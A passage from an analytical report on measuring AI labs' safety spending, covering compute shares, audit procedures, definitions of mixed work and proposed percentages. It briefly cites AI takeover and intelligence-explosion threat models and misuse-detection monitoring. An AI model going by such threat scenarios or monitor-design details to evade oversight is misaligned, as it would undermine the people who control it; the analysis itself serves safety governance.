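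A single week is also a short period for a company that trains large models in bursts. If a new training run increased research compute by half the following week and safety work stayed the same, safety's share would fall from 6 to 4 percent. The share would rise when a run finished, even if safety work didn't change. Averages over a quarter or a year would better reflect the company's priorities.

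News reports disagree about what a second number in the disclosure, about 12 percent, measures. According to IT之家, it is safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, which would be about twice safety's share of Anthropic's research compute overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research accounted for about 12 percent of all Anthropic's research compute, which would not measure safety's share. Anyone citing 12 percent as Anthropic's safety share would first need to check which of these the company meant.

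The 6 percent figure is a measurement, and reporting it doesn't commit Anthropic to staying at that level. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together. EconoTimes writes that Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety as one example of how compute figures might be useful. The 6 percent could serve as a baseline if Anthropic later adopts a minimum share or a law imposes one.

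#### Comparing companies

OpenAI promised 20 percent of a fixed amount of compute from 2023 for safety, while Anthropic reported actually using 6 percent of a much later and probably much larger amount, so the two figures can't show which company was more generous. If OpenAI's pledge is read as 5 percent a year, it was a smaller percentage than Anthropic reported, though of a different base.

A percentage from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek would be comparable with Anthropic's only if the company also calculated it as a share of research and development compute and excluded both classifiers and mixed work. A company that counted its misuse filters could report 15 percent while doing less alignment research than Anthropic. IT之家 reports that Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes, and that comparisons between labs still need a common method and independent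 checks.

### Safety's share of publications

Published research is much easier to count than computing power. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from an index of Google DeepMind's publications that starts in 2023. An AI model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then classed each item as safety or not and fitted a separate trend for each company.

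The safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind but fell clearly at Anthropic, which is surprising because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The analyst, who thinks safety's share of research should be very high, suggests Anthropic's reputation mostly dates from around 2023. But the analyst also says Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before, with the share falling only because its product teams have more to announce.

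The samples for OpenAI and Anthropic are small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Anthropic has about 17 posts a year, so reclassifying one would change the share by about 6 points. Google DeepMind's sample is much larger, but it consists of papers, and the analyst warns that adding a paper to an index is very different from posting on a company's blog. The trend within each company is therefore more informative than any ranking of the three.

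Titles can also mislead. The Superalignment team's December 2023 paper is titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision*. A model given only the title could easily classify it as capability research.

Even if every publication were classified correctly, the counts wouldn't show what a company spends. One post may describe a week's work by two people, and another a training run that cost millions of dollars. The counts also depend on what companies choose to publish. Safety's share of a lab's publications will rise without any more safety work if the lab stops publishing capability research to keep it from competitors, and will fall if the lab keeps its findings about dangerous weaknesses secret. Someone judging a fixed share can at best use publication counts to spot sudden changes and ask the company about them.

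### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index about twice a year. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven independent experts in AI and governance graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition, published in July, and that Anthropic came first in five of the six areas they assessed. According to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), the experts concluded overall that the industry is failing to deal with "existential" threats.

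The index has an advantage over a count of blog posts because experts can judge the quality of a company's safety plans and consider whether the company follows them. But those judgements cover many things, and Krishan reports that the panel ranked Anthropic first while criticising its "questionable military engagements". Two readers could accept every judgement and still disagree about which company is safest if they weigh military use and protection against loss of control differently.

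The sponsor's views also influence the index. An institute that campaigns on extreme risks will give them a prominent place in its index, and a company that considers those risks remote may see its low grade as a difference of opinion. The panel's independence reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because the index's designer chooses which questions the experts answer.

Anthropic, the top-ranked company, reported using about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in the same month that the index appeared. A company may be able to lead the industry without devoting a very large share of compute to safety, because good governance and transparency don't need much compute. Or 6 percent may be too little and the other companies worse, which would fit the panel's low opinion of the industry as a whole. One company's figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

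Comparable spending figures for all nine companies also wouldn't show whether higher spending leads to better grades. With only nine data points, the correlation between spending and grades would have to reach about 0.67, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Even then, careful leaders might be the reason for both the higher spending and the better grades, so a law that forced a less careful company to spend the same percentage might not improve its grade.

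The index is more useful for tracking whether companies keep their promises. Krishan writes that the summer edition found companies reversing earlier bans on military work and changing their positions on "red lines", limits they had said they would not cross. In the same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review that found leading AI companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. Neither report covers spending shares, but a company that can quietly weaken a safety protocol can probably also weaken an internal budget rule.

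### Surveys of company spending

IBM and other companies have promoted surveys of businesses that use AI. These surveys link higher spending on AI ethics or governance to better results and, unlike the lab figures, seem to cover many companies with different levels of spending. IBM also sells software and consulting for AI governance, so it benefits if executives conclude that such spending pays.

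That interest doesn't make the answers false. The larger problem is that companies choose how much to spend, and those that spend more on ethics probably differ in other ways. Suppose 100 companies have long experience with AI and earn an average return of 20 percent on their AI projects, while 100 beginners earn 10 percent. Eighty of the experienced companies spend heavily on AI ethics, but only 20 of the beginners do. Assume that this spending has no effect at all on returns. The average return among the heavy spenders is

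$$\frac{80 \times 20 + 20 \times 10}{100} = 18 \text{ percent},$$

and among the others it is

$$\frac{20 \times 20 + 80 \times 10}{100} = 12 \text{ percent}.$$

In this example, the heavy spenders earn 50% more than the rest, although ethics spending had no effect on their earnings. A survey that compared only these two groups would find a strong relationship, and a larger sample would make the figure more precise but no less misleading. Comparing experienced companies with one another would remove the difference. In a real survey, researchers can correct only for characteristics they have measured, and careful management is hard to measure.

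Causation can also run the other way. A company whose AI projects are already profitable can afford an ethics team, while one that is losing money may cut its team. And an executive who reports both the spending and the results may overstate both out of pride in the company's AI programme.

For frontier AI developers, these surveys also measure the wrong outcome. A bank that checks its lending model for bias may profit by avoiding fines and keeping customers. A frontier lab's work on controlling future models mostly protects people outside the company from an event that may never happen. Even a perfect experiment on how ethics spending affects profits would therefore provide little evidence on whether a 10 percent safety share lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

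## Deciding what counts as safety spending and checking the figures

Anthropic left mixed work out of its 6 percent, while OpenAI's reply to the senators broadened the work its 20 percent covered. To interpret a company's safety share, readers therefore need to know how the company classified its spending and whether an outsider has checked the classification.

### Work that is hard to classify

Some of a lab's work is clearly safety or capability research, but much of it is harder to classify. The clear cases include a study of how to detect a model that hides its goals, which is safety research, and training a bigger model to write better software, which is capability research.

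The largest sums in dispute will probably be for training that makes a model both safer and more useful. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. This teaches a model to refuse to help build a bomb, but also to follow instructions, which customers pay for. A company could count the whole training run as safety, none of it, or some fraction. It could also count only the extra computing that the safety material required. If the run takes 10 million chip-hours and would have taken 9 million without that material, 1 million would count. This method comes closest to measuring what the company spends for the sake of safety, but it requires an estimate of a run that never took place. How mixed work is counted also affects the downside of a fixed share, since Gan finds that committing early to a constant share has little downside unless safety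 work also advances capability.

Spending on misuse safeguards is hard to count because the safeguards are spread across the whole life of a model. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes five current practices: filtering the training data, further training after the main run, monitoring, controlling who gets access, and testing before release. The first two happen while the company is building the model, so their costs are mixed with the cost of training. The cost of monitoring used to be easier to separate, because a company could run its filters as separate programs and add up their compute.

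*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each conversation right after it replies. Following a short added instruction, the model reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should look at it. On one recent model, the method caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger filter flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless conversations. Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. If a conversation is 5,000 words long and the assessment adds 100, a separate filter of the same size would have to read all 5,000 words, while self-assessment would process only the added 100, using roughly a fiftieth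 of the compute.

Anthropic uses self-assessment alongside its other filters. A lab that replaced its filters with a similar method would report much less safety compute, even if it caught just as much misuse. A compute floor would give the lab a reason to keep the method that uses more compute. Zhang and colleagues also find that the assessments improve as the models do, and a lab could use this to argue that ordinary capability research is safety spending. A written definition should rule that argument out, because accepting it would let a lab count almost any spending as safety spending.

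Cybersecurity is partly a safety measure and partly an ordinary business expense. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the company's safeguards. Preventing this protects the public, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. A sensible rule is to count only protection beyond what a similar company without dangerous models would buy, which excludes things like office laptops and spam filters. Most of the cost is for people and equipment, so a budget set as a share of compute would largely miss it. Training a model to find software flaws differs from these protections because it improves a skill that attackers want, even if the lab intends the model for defence.

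Evaluations are hard to classify because safety and capability teams can use the same results. A test of whether a model can run machine-learning experiments unaided helps a safety team judge how dangerous the model is, but the tasks the model fails also show a capability team what to train. It might be possible to classify the test from a record of who received the results and whether anyone trained the model on similar tasks, but not from its name alone.

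Safety teams also use AI agents to write code and run experiments. An agent may use only 100 chip-hours itself but start an experiment that uses 10,000, and it may work for several teams. If the lab later trains its next model on the agent's transcripts, the safety team's budget has paid for training data. To classify this compute, the lab has to track what the agent started and how its output was used, as well as which team requested it.

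### Why some researchers prefer to count too much as capability work

Westover and Sheffield approach the problem from the other side. They want to limit the compute that companies spend on improving their models, so they define "capabilities activities" and then exclude certain kinds of work. They set three requirements for a definition:

- Restricting the compute for capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
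- This should remain true when companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the restriction.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

Classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield accept a more complicated definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and lets them keep serving outside customers, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. They exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among other things, from capability work. They suggest dropping one or both of these exclusions if they prove too hard to judge, so that the work would count as capability work.

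Their preference for counting too much as capability work makes sense under a cap. Counting harmless work takes up some room that the company could have used for something else, but missing real capability work defeats the purpose of the cap. A company will also try to keep capability work out of the count, since every project it can redescribe as safety leaves more room for capability research. Such omissions will therefore probably grow over time if nobody guards against them.

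Counting too much as capability work does more harm under a cap than under a floor. Suppose a cap limits capability work to 15 percent of compute, and a lab wants to spend 5 percent on training that makes its model both more honest and more useful. If this training counts as capability work, it has to fit within the 15 percent, where it competes directly with capability research. Under a safety floor, the same training wouldn't count toward the floor, but the lab could still fund it from the general budget, where its commercial value should help it win support. Work that customers won't pay for most needs a protected share, so a strict definition of safety work suits a floor better than it may first appear.

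Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for a limit on compute but a poor rule for a share of money or staff, since some useful safety work needs little compute.

Before anyone can use this classification for a floor, it also needs at least three categories (safety, capability and other), with safety defined directly, because work that isn't capability research isn't necessarily safety research. "Narrow product development", for example, could include redesigning a chatbot's menus, which has no effect on safety. A lab could therefore double its non-capability work without hiring any safety researchers.

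### From a computer log to a published figure

A share of compute is easier to check than a share of money or staff time. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that it is technically feasible for outsiders to measure compute, for example by examining operations per second or the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. Larsen and Dean set out a procedure, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, for turning a company's computer records into a published figure.

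The company first logs everything that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research, the log also records the code and data, which agent started the job, and which jobs and agents that job started. For models answering customers or staff, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the output feeds into training. The company also keeps transcripts, unless it has promised a customer not to store them. This log would solve many of the difficulties with AI agents, because an auditor could follow a chain of jobs from a safety team's first request to its last experiment.

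The company then converts its different chips to a common unit, such as an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip. The conversion can change the result considerably. Suppose a safety team uses 1,000 hours on H100s while everyone else uses 1,000 hours on a newer chip that does 2.5 times as much work. Safety has 50 percent of the raw hours, but only

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 2.5 \times 1{,}000} \approx 29 \text{ percent}$$

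of the converted hours. Without the conversion, a lab could raise its safety share by moving its oldest chips to the safety team.

Next, AI systems and people classify each job as capability work or not. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This covers experiments to improve algorithms or data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally for any of these purposes. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use its supposedly non-capability compute to greatly advance its models.

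The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle. Some chips are spares, some are out of service, and some sit in new racks that aren't in use yet. Without this estimate, the uses wouldn't add up to the total, and nobody could tell whether the missing hours were idle or the log was incomplete.

The company then publishes its figures, perhaps every two weeks. The report would explain the method, give the chip conversion rates, estimate the error and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen so that a project using twice as much compute is twice as likely to appear. If a fraction *f* of the non-capability compute really went to capability work, the chance that at least one such project appears in 30 independent draws is

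$$1 - (1 - f)^{30}.$$

The chance is about 96 percent at a rate of 10 percent, and about 45 percent at a rate of 2 percent. If the 2 percent rate continued through six reports, the chance would rise to about 97 percent. Publishing a misclassified project helps only if a reader can recognise the misclassification from the description, so the descriptions have to be specific.

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their figures where false reporting is punishable. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large AI developers to publish, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated law with real penalties. An outside auditor would verify each disclosure.

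### An example disclosure and its likely error

Larsen and Dean illustrate the result by comparing an invented company before and after it moves compute away from capability research. The figures are percentages of the company's total compute.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Serving customers, with the output used in training | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 11 |
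| Capability research and development | 64 | 19 |
| Other research and development | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The second row counts as capability work because the customers' conversations help train later models. Capability work therefore falls from 66 to 20 percent.

The table isn't detailed enough to determine the company's safety share. For the period before the change, the company could report 8 percent if it counted both its classifiers and its "other" research, or 4 percent if it left out the classifiers. Even 4 percent could be too high, since "other" research need not be about safety. Splitting the "other" row into safety and non-safety research would make the disclosure usable for a spending floor.

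Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies under a strict limit would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. If that means 6 percent of all compute, an auditor could easily tell a company at 66 percent from one obeying a 15 percent cap, but a reported 4 percent for safety could be anything from zero to 10 percent. If it means 6 percent of each figure, the 4 percent would be accurate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Anyone who wants to use these disclosures to enforce a small minimum share for safety would first need to know the error in the safety figure.

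The method is also very new. Larsen and Dean published it quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they write that they are not very confident in any of its details. It closely matches Westover and Sheffield's classification, but this is only limited support because Larsen commented on a draft of that work and the two pieces came out on the same day.

### What an auditor can miss

A false figure can come from executives who lie, employees who hide work from their leaders, or a company that meets the measure while defeating its purpose, without anyone lying outright. Larsen and Dean worry most about compute outside the company's own logged systems and about capability work labelled as something else. They want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither. Such a statement wouldn't stop someone determined to cheat, but it would make it harder to pass off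 a false figure as a difference over definitions. They also expect a chief executive and board to check the figures much more carefully themselves if they could be punished for a false report.

An auditor who sees only the final spreadsheet can check the arithmetic but not whether the log is complete or the labels are right. At least one company is starting to give outsiders better access. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, as it had planned, and he wants legislation to require both auditing and outside evaluators.

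Good access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. The case also shows why evaluations are hard to classify, since evidence from a risk assessment was apparently useful enough to competitors that Anthropic kept it secret.

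METR had secured in advance the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. An auditor of a safety share should ask for the same right. Competitors could learn a lot from descriptions of 30 research projects, even if the percentages may reveal little, so a company might want to shorten the descriptions until they are useless. The auditor should then be free to report that the public descriptions contain too little detail to support the company's classification.

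### One lab's budget under three definitions

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on research, safety and security, including compute and salaries. The table applies three definitions to the same accounts, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Spending | Cost | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control research | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, used only for safety decisions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
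| AI agents working for the safety team | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Misuse filters on products | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests shared with capability teams | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Training that makes models safer and more useful | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ordinary office cybersecurity | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Everything else, mostly capability research | 740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
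| Total counted as safety | | 40 | 130 | 260 |
| Safety share | | 4 percent | 13 percent | 26 percent |

All three definitions can reasonably be defended. The narrow definition covers only research and testing with no expected benefit to the product. It leaves out the agents because this lab trains later models on their transcripts. The middle definition adds the agents, the filters, the protection of the weights and half the cost of the shared tests. The broad definition includes anything that makes a model or the company safer.

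With a 10 percent floor, the lab would have to spend another $60 million on safety under the narrow definition. It would exceed the floor by $30 million under the middle definition and by $160 million under the broad one. Under the broad definition, it could move the $40 million for alignment research and dangerous-ability tests into capability research and still report spending 22 percent on safety.

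A less obvious weakness of the middle definition is that a lab's safety share can rise just because it gains users. If the lab's users doubled and the cost of its filters doubled to $80 million, the share would rise from 13 to about 16 percent without any new research. The filters may be well worth the money, but a growing company would have to pay for them anyway.

Most of the gap between the middle and broad shares comes from the decision about how much mixed training to count as safety spending. Counting half of that $100 million would raise the middle share from 13 to 18 percent, and every further tenth would add another point. Nobody can measure the right fraction precisely, so a lab that needs a few more points will be tempted to choose a higher one.

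A floor on narrow safety research, with separate minimums for misuse safeguards and security, would avoid most of these problems. The percentage would have to be lower than the figures people usually hear. For this lab, a 6 percent floor using the narrow definition would require $20 million of new research, while a 20 percent floor using the broad definition would require no new spending. The lab should also publish every row so that readers who prefer another definition can calculate the share themselves.

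### A checklist for a written definition

A company, funder or legislator should settle the following points in writing before choosing the percentage.

1. State what the share is for, then list what doesn't count. For a research share, the exclusions might be ordinary office security, general product testing, and capability training that happens to improve a safeguard. South Korea's experience with its construction budgets suggests that a list of exclusions will age better than a list of approved purchases.

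2. Choose one treatment for mixed projects and apply it to all of them. The safest default is to count nothing unless the team can show a separate extra cost for safety. If the company prefers fractions, someone outside the project should set them before the work begins. The rule should also cover a project that changes halfway through, such as a safety test that the capability team later uses for training.

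3. Name the person or body that rules on disputes. The head of safety may want a wide definition to protect the team's projects or a narrow one to get more money, and the head of research has the opposite interests, so neither should decide. An outside auditor or a board committee could rule within a fixed time and publish its reasons in general terms. Before the rule takes effect, two reviewers should separately classify the same 50 projects. If they disagree on 15, the definition needs more work.

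4. Have the auditor draw the sample of projects, in proportion to what they cost. For a safety floor, the sample should come from the projects that the company counts as safety, and the auditor should read the underlying records and talk to the staff. If the auditor rejects 10 percent of the sampled spending, the company should lower its reported share accordingly, not just relabel the projects that happened to be in the sample.

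5. Announce changes before they take effect, keep the old wording public, and report the share under both definitions for at least a year. If the lab in the example moved from the narrow definition to the middle one, its share would more than triple without any new spending. Anthropic offers a useful model in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It publishes numbered versions with their effective dates and marked-up copies that show the changes, and it issued three versions between late April and early July 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* similarly keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or significantly changed, along with their target dates.

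## Choosing what the share is a percentage of, and how large it is

Once a company has defined safety spending, it should choose the base before the percentage.

### What 10 percent provides

Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The table applies a 10 percent share to these figures, in millions of dollars. The Anthropic column is less certain because it relies on press reports.

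| Base | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | 970 | 31 | 31 |
| All compute | 680 | 18 | 19 |
| Research compute | 410 | 14 | 18 |
| Revenue | 450 | 5 | 3 |

A share of the research budget would fall between the figures for research compute and for all spending, depending on what the company pays its researchers.

At Anthropic, 10 percent of revenue and 10 percent of research compute came to nearly the same amount. At Z.ai, the revenue share would have been about a seventh of the research compute share, because the company spent far more on research than it earned. A lab that trained a powerful model before selling anything would owe nothing under a revenue rule.

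The bases can also move in different directions. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, while its compute costs rose from 48 to 58 percent of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). A safety budget set at 10 percent of revenue would have grown by 47 percent, one set at 10 percent of compute costs would have grown by about 78 percent, and one set at 10 percent of staff costs would have shrunk by 8 percent. Staff costs fell because some employees' share options had fully vested, so the safety team would have lost money for an accounting reason. A share based on staff should therefore be a percentage of headcount rather than of staff costs.

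A share of compute costs has a similar weakness. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Suppose the short-term chips cost 50 percent more per hour, and the company charged the safety team the short-term price for all its compute. A 10 percent share of costs would then buy the team only about 8 percent of the chip-hours. Measuring the share in converted chip-hours avoids the problem.

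### When the company grows

OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20 percent of a fixed base, the compute it had secured by that July. Suppose this base was 100 units, and OpenAI spread the 20 units evenly over four years while its capacity tripled every year.

| Year | Compute the company holds | Compute for safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5 percent |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 1.7 percent |
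| 3 | 900 | 5 | 0.6 percent |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 | 0.2 percent |

A pledge of 20 percent of whatever the company held at the time would have required 540 units in the fourth year, 108 times as many.

Tripling is a realistic rate. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's data centre capacity about tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI's forecasts suggest growth of perhaps 2.5 times a year through 2027. Anthropic is growing faster. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), another Epoch AI analysis, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If compute quadrupled every year, the five units would be less than 0.1 percent of the total by the fourth year.

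Revenue has recently grown even faster. Epoch AI (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, a 7.5-fold annual growth rate. Over those months, a safety budget set as a fixed share of revenue would have grown about twice as fast as compute spending, although Anthropic's third quarter shows that compute can overtake revenue again within months.

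A moving base can also go out of date. If a lab sets aside 10 percent of last year's compute and its compute has tripled since, the safety team gets 3.3 percent of this year's. Basing the share on the previous quarter's compute would give the team about 7.6 percent. Chinese chemical companies can base their safety budgets on the previous year's revenue because few of them triple in size in a year. A fast-growing lab needs to use current compute, or a forecast that it corrects at the end of each quarter.

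One objection to a moving base is that safety research may not need more resources as the company grows. If an experiment needs a million chip-hours however many chips the lab owns, a constant percentage will eventually provide more than the team can use. But many experiments have to use the newest models, which take more compute to run and retrain. A lab could reasonably set a falling percentage for work on small models and a constant one for work on its largest, but it should do so openly rather than let a fixed base shrink the share unnoticed.

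### When compute moves to customers

A company can also shift compute between research and customers without growing. In the example by Larsen and Dean, research of all kinds falls from 68 to 30 percent of a company's compute as it moves chips to serving customers. A floor of 10 percent of research compute would fall from 6.8 to 3 percent of the company's total, while a floor of 10 percent of all compute would stay at 10 percent.

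Using research compute as the base can also make a company look more committed to safety than it is. Suppose the company in this example cuts its capability research from 64 to 19 percent of all compute and leaves its other research at 4 percent. If all of that other research is safety work, safety's share of research compute rises from about 6 to 17 percent, although the safety team has no more compute than before. The cut in capability research may itself lower risk, but readers who saw only the higher share would probably assume that the company had expanded its safety work.

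Total compute is usually the better base for a minimum share for safety research, because a company can't shrink it by relabelling research as customer service. But a lab that gained many customers would owe more safety research even if it wasn't developing more dangerous models, though it could use the customers' fees to pay for the work. The rule also doesn't settle whether the compute should come from serving customers or from capability research, a choice that Gan has modelled. Monitoring needs its own budget, set per conversation or per hour of agent activity.

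Proposals are hard to compare if readers confuse shares of research compute with shares of all compute. Research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that was still true in July 2026, the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety was about 3.6 percent of all its compute. A proposal for 25 percent of all compute would then be about seven times Anthropic's reported share, not the four times you get by comparing 25 percent with 6 percent, though Anthropic's figure leaves out classifiers and mixed work.

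California's SB 27 shows how a company could keep some of its compute out of the base that a law defines. Lifland and colleagues point out that the bill's limits on research compute cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a company could move research to smaller models. The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations, so a company with several types of chip could pick the counting method and assign its chips to make its research share look as small as possible. A company subject to a safety floor would have the same opportunity to shrink the base. The floor should therefore specify one counting method and cover all of the company's compute, including what it rents.

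### Where the proposed percentages come from

SB 27 doesn't yet set a percentage for its limit on research compute. It would also let California's Office of Emergency Services set a minimum amount of compute for safety from July 2027. Officials may soon need a method for choosing that minimum, and the best-known proposals offer little help.

#### One-third of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues propose spending a third of AI research budgets on safety and describe this as comparable to what companies and public funders spend on capabilities, but they give no calculation. If the other two thirds went to capabilities, safety would receive half as much as capabilities, so "comparable" is a loose description.

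The comparison expresses the view that a company should take the dangers of its technology about as seriously as the technology itself. Many people would agree, but equal importance doesn't imply equal cost. A car maker can treat brakes as being as important as engines without spending the same on both.

The paper's better argument for spending more is that researchers have done comparatively little work on many of these problems. It cites estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Early work in a neglected field is often productive because nobody has yet tried the obvious experiments. This supports an increase from a very low level, but it doesn't show whether the increase should stop at 10 percent or 33 percent. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time.

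#### Twenty-five percent at a set capability score

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, proposes tying the share to how capable AI has become. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Companies would commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models reach a score of 205, and more after that.

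The figure of 205 comes from comparing two disasters. The post puts the damage from the Chernobyl nuclear accident at $700 billion, and the damage from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which it considers arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. Chernobyl was therefore about 120 to 230 times as costly, or roughly seven to eight doublings. The post assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169, so adding those doublings gives a score between about 203 and 208.

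The result depends largely on the assumption about doubling. If danger doubled every ten points, the same reasoning would give a score of about 240, and if it doubled every three points, about 190. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. It comes from a past relationship between the index and the length of tasks that models can complete, which may have little to do with how much damage the models can cause.

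ptd also calls 25 percent "obviously, not enough", since the post cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210 points. The aim is a commitment that companies might actually accept and that would set a precedent for stricter ones. This is a reasonable political argument, but a percentage chosen for its acceptability shouldn't later serve as an estimate of what safety costs.

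#### A ceiling on capability research

Larsen and Dean cap capability research at 15 percent for a different reason, to buy time. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

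A simple calculation gives a delay of similar length. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, uses 66 for capability research, and triples its compute every year. A 15 percent cap immediately cuts capability research to 15 units, but the cap rises with the company's total compute and reaches 66 units after about 16 months, or about 13 months if compute quadruples every year. A percentage cap therefore delays growth in capability research but doesn't stop it.

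A safety floor of 25 percent might not slow AI development at all, because a company could meet it without cutting capability research. Before the shift of compute to customers, Larsen and Dean's invented company uses at most 8 percent of its compute for safety, including its misuse filters. It could take the other 17 points entirely from customers and leave capability research at 66 percent. A floor therefore suits someone who wants more safety research, but a ceiling on capability research is a better fit for someone who mainly wants to slow AI development.

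The AI Futures Project modelled its own proposal to reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. It assumed that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research, so the effective limit would be 10 percent. The group doesn't derive the 25 percent from a list of safety projects and their costs.

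It also warns that if capability research is limited to a constant percentage, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. Extra time would be more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. This is an argument for tightening the limit as models improve.

### Why nuclear costs don't give a percentage

ptd's 25 percent is the midpoint of a claimed range of 20 to 30 percent for the part of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety. One of the post's two sources for this is a summary of reactor makers' answers to a European survey about small reactors. The post also describes the range as a lower bound, so its midpoint isn't an estimate of the typical cost.

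Even a precise figure would be hard to apply to AI, because the share of a reactor's budget that goes to safety is a result of the design process, not a target set in advance. Regulators require the plant to withstand certain accidents, and engineers add containment, backup cooling and duplicate controls until it does. A plant that failed to meet the requirements couldn't open even if it had spent 25 percent of its budget on safety.

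The percentage can also fall as plants become safer. Some newer reactors use gravity and natural circulation to cool the core in an emergency, so they need fewer pumps and backup generators. If this lowers the cost of safety equipment from $2 billion to $1.5 billion while the rest of the plant still costs $6 billion, the safety share drops from 25 to 20 percent. A fixed minimum of 25 percent would force the owner to spend another $500 million for no obvious reason.

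The nuclear figure also measures the one-off cost of building a plant from well-understood technology, while an AI share usually funds continuing research. The nuclear approach is closer to a gate than to a fixed share. Aviation works similarly. The AI Futures Project notes that American regulators allow no more than a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and aircraft makers spend whatever it takes to meet that standard. An AI company would find a comparable limit much harder to use because it cannot reliably calculate the chance of catastrophe.

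### What the next dollar buys

Economists would have a company add money to its safety budget as long as each extra dollar reduces expected losses by more than a dollar. A safety team may have done excellent work with its first $50 million and still have nothing useful to do with another $10 million.

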